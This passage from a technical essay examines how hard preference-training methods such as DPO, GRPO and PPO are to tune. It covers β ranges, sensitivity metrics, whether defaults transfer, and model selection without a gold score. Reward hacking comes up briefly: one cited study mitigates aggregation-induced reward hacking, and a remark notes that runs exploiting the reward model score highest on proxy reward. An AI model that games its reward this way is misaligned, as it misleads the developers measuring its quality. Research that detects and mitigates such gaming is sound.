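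Length-normalized DPO allows a more exact comparison, because dividing its β by the response length gives roughly the equivalent β for ordinary DPO. For responses of 120 tokens, the range of 1 to 3.5 that Ahrabian and colleagues searched for length-normalized DPO corresponds to 0.008 to 0.029 in ordinary DPO. Of the five values they tried for ordinary DPO, only 0.01 falls in that range, and the other four (0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) are larger. A large β keeps the policy near the SFT model, which could be why so many DPO runs learned little. With five values between 0.005 and 0.05, DPO might have looked about as robust as the other methods.

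Ahrabian and colleagues chose the ranges by widening each until results levelled off or became extremely variable. That is reasonable for finding the best result, but searching the range a newcomer would plausibly try would be a more informative way to measure robustness. By that standard, the wide range for DPO is partly fair, because 0.1 is a common default.

*Beyond Success Rates* (2026), a study of agents that learn to reach goals from fixed data, has the same limitation. It searched different ranges for its two settings and presents its sensitivity figures as describing only those ranges. A grid can also be too coarse, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example of a sweep that may have skipped over the best value. This is a risk with β because accuracy does not steadily rise or fall as β increases. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO,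 and DAPO* (2025) reports that a larger β makes GRPO training more stable, but that too large a β limits exploration and makes learning less efficient.

Reporting the worst result as well as the best can help readers rely less on the grid. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for AMRP, its mitigation for training on several rewards at once. On mathematics problems, AMRP averaged 60.7% with its default settings and 54.5% with the worst ones tried. A fixed weighting of the rewards scored 37.5% and a stronger rival 51.2%. AMRP's lead over the stronger rival is therefore 9.6 points at its best and 3.3 at its worst, so most of the lead depends on good settings, but some of it does not. The paper changed only one setting at a time, though, so two poor choices together might do worse. It also gives a single score for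 each rival, so readers can't judge how hard the rivals are to tune.

(The comparison of each loss's three best settings by Gorbatovski and colleagues is a milder check, which mainly catches a lead that rests on one lucky setting.)

### Measures from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers have worked on measuring sensitivity directly, mostly with simulated robots and games. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define an algorithm's sensitivity as

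(average score when each task gets its own best setting) − (average score of the best single setting for all tasks)

with scores first put on a common scale. Suppose one setting scores 0.9 on summarization and 0.5 on dialogue, another scores 0.6 and 0.9, and a third scores 0.8 on both. Tuning for each task gives an average of 0.9, the third setting gives 0.8, and the sensitivity is 0.1. The expected best score measures how hard it is to find a good setting for one task. This measure instead gives the loss from using the same setting everywhere.

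Adkins and colleagues used it to study PPO with six kinds of normalization on five simulated robots. They tried 625 settings with 200 runs each, for a total of more than 4 million runs across the PPO variants and robots. No kind of normalization both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. All three ways of normalizing the advantage raised both. Normalizing within small batches raised the score more than it raised sensitivity, while the other two ways raised sensitivity more.

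Batch-wise advantage normalization also improved PPO's results on programming problems in experiments by Xu and colleagues. So a technique that improves a baseline's best result can make the baseline harder to tune, and comparing only the best results would miss the added difficulty. Whether this happens when PPO trains a language model against a learned reward model is unknown.

The measure depends on the choice of tasks, just as a percentile depends on the grid. Adkins and colleagues point out that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy tasks where every setting does well.

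### Do good defaults transfer?

If a method's published defaults worked everywhere, nobody would need to tune it. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of this in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They tuned ten algorithms that learn from fixed data, using up to 114 datasets from robotics, navigation and Atari games. To build better defaults for an algorithm, they took the top 10% of runs on each of many tasks and used the median value of each setting. They then tried these defaults on 25 held-out tasks.

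On a scale where 1 is the performance of the policy that generated the data, the software library's defaults scored 0.47, the new defaults 0.70 and full tuning 0.93. The new defaults therefore achieved about half of the gain from full tuning without any trials on the new task. The other half was hard to get with defaults because the most important setting often changed between tasks. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites similar evidence that sensitivity and the ranking of algorithms vary widely between tasks.

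Omi and colleagues also found that most of the improvement in score came within the first 25 to 50 trials. On robotics and navigation tasks, the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle than the scores did. A tuning budget large enough to get a good model may therefore be too small to show which method is better.

Defaults can also fail to transfer in preference training. The best β for DPO varied from 0.003 to 0.05 across the models and tasks that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned. Defaults can fail even more abruptly between related algorithms. GRPO and GSPO both limit, or clip, how much an update can change the policy, but GSPO does so for whole responses instead of single tokens. A clipping value of 0.2 is normal for GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the same value caused an immediate numerical failure in GSPO, where the safe value was around 0.0003.

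### Adding one setting to remove another

New methods often add settings, but the number of settings is a poor guide to how hard a method is to tune. A second measure from Adkins and colleagues is the smallest number of settings that a developer has to tune for each task to keep 95% of the fully tuned score.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, estimate a similar number from the results of a random search. They argue that close to the best settings the loss is roughly quadratic, plus random noise. Leaving the noise aside, the chance that a random trial lands within ε of the best possible loss is then proportional to

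ε^(d/2)

where d is the effective number of settings. Halving the remaining gap to the best loss takes 2^(d/2) times as many trials, which is twice as many for d = 2 and eight times as many for d = 6. The formula fitted the results of 1,024 training runs in each of three experiments, one of them on a small language model. A new setting that hardly affects the loss leaves d almost unchanged, so it costs little. If it also makes a sensitive setting harmless, d falls and the search gets shorter.

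An adaptive KL penalty, which adjusts β to hold the KL divergence near a target, is a simple case. The developer chooses the target instead of β, and the method adds a rule for adjusting β. But doubling every reward changes the appropriate β without changing the appropriate target, so a developer who switches reward models might have less retuning to do.

HEPO, from *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), makes a similar trade in robotics. It trains on the real task reward together with a hand-written heuristic reward, whose weight normally needs careful tuning. HEPO has a coefficient that updates itself during training, and the speed of those updates is a new setting. HEPO's developers tuned the weight for the baseline but not for HEPO, the reverse of the usual imbalance. They also tested how HEPO responded to changes in the weight and in the update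 speed. A paper that claims easier tuning needs both tests, because otherwise the difficulty may just have moved to the new setting.

### Tuning without a gold score

Ahrabian and colleagues ranked all their runs with the same gold reward model that produced the final scores. A developer of a real product has to try a good setting and then, without a gold score, recognize that its run was the good one.

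The second step also favors a robust method. Suppose a developer runs 20 settings each of methods A and B, and one of A's settings is good while five of B's are. An AI judge compares each model with the SFT model on 200 prompts, so each measured win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, the setting with the highest measured win rate is truly a good one about 65% of the time for A and 98% for B. On average, the chosen models have true win rates of about 57.2% and 59.8%. The developer therefore does better with B, even though the two methods' best settings are equally good and the search included them.

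Using 2,000 prompts per setting would fix this problem, because the standard error falls to 1.1 points and both searches almost always end at a good setting. Adding prompts would not correct a bias in the judge, such as one toward long responses, which might steer the search to the wrong setting every time. Choosing by proxy reward would be worse, because the runs that exploit the reward model most have the highest proxy scores. A method that gives decent quality over its whole plausible range limits the damage from either mistake. This can justify choosing it over a method whose best setting gives somewhat higher quality but is hard to identify.

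Some teams tune without a systematic search. For *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), researchers trained a model with GRPO but lacked the compute for a full sweep, so they mostly kept the software's default settings and adjusted them after looking at the quality and variety of the model's outputs. Reading outputs should reveal a collapse into repetition, but probably not a two-point difference in win rate.

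Omi and colleagues describe earlier work in robotics that could often rank trained policies correctly from logged data alone, without running them again. The equivalent for language models would be to rank policies using the existing preference data. That is less promising because the reward model was trained on the same data, which may not reveal its errors on the policies' new responses.

### Can a large laboratory just do the search?

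If both methods reach the same peak, a large laboratory might argue that the best model is worth a single search of 11,000 GPU-hours, after which it can reuse the settings for many models and ignore robustness. This seems right for small and medium models, provided that the laboratory has a good judge and that its data and reward model do not change much between runs. Easier tuning is then worth only the compute it saves, and a method that uses more compute per run could be a bad choice.

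The reply is weaker for the largest models. Extensive search "becomes impossible at scale", according to Lourie and colleagues (2025), so researchers rely on recipes they expect to work across sizes. A laboratory would search on smaller models and reuse the settings. But the best β for DPO fell from 0.01 to 0.003 between a 3-billion and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same chat data. If a method works well only in a narrow range of settings, a shift of that size could make the large run perform much worse than expected from the small ones, and there may be no budget for a second attempt.
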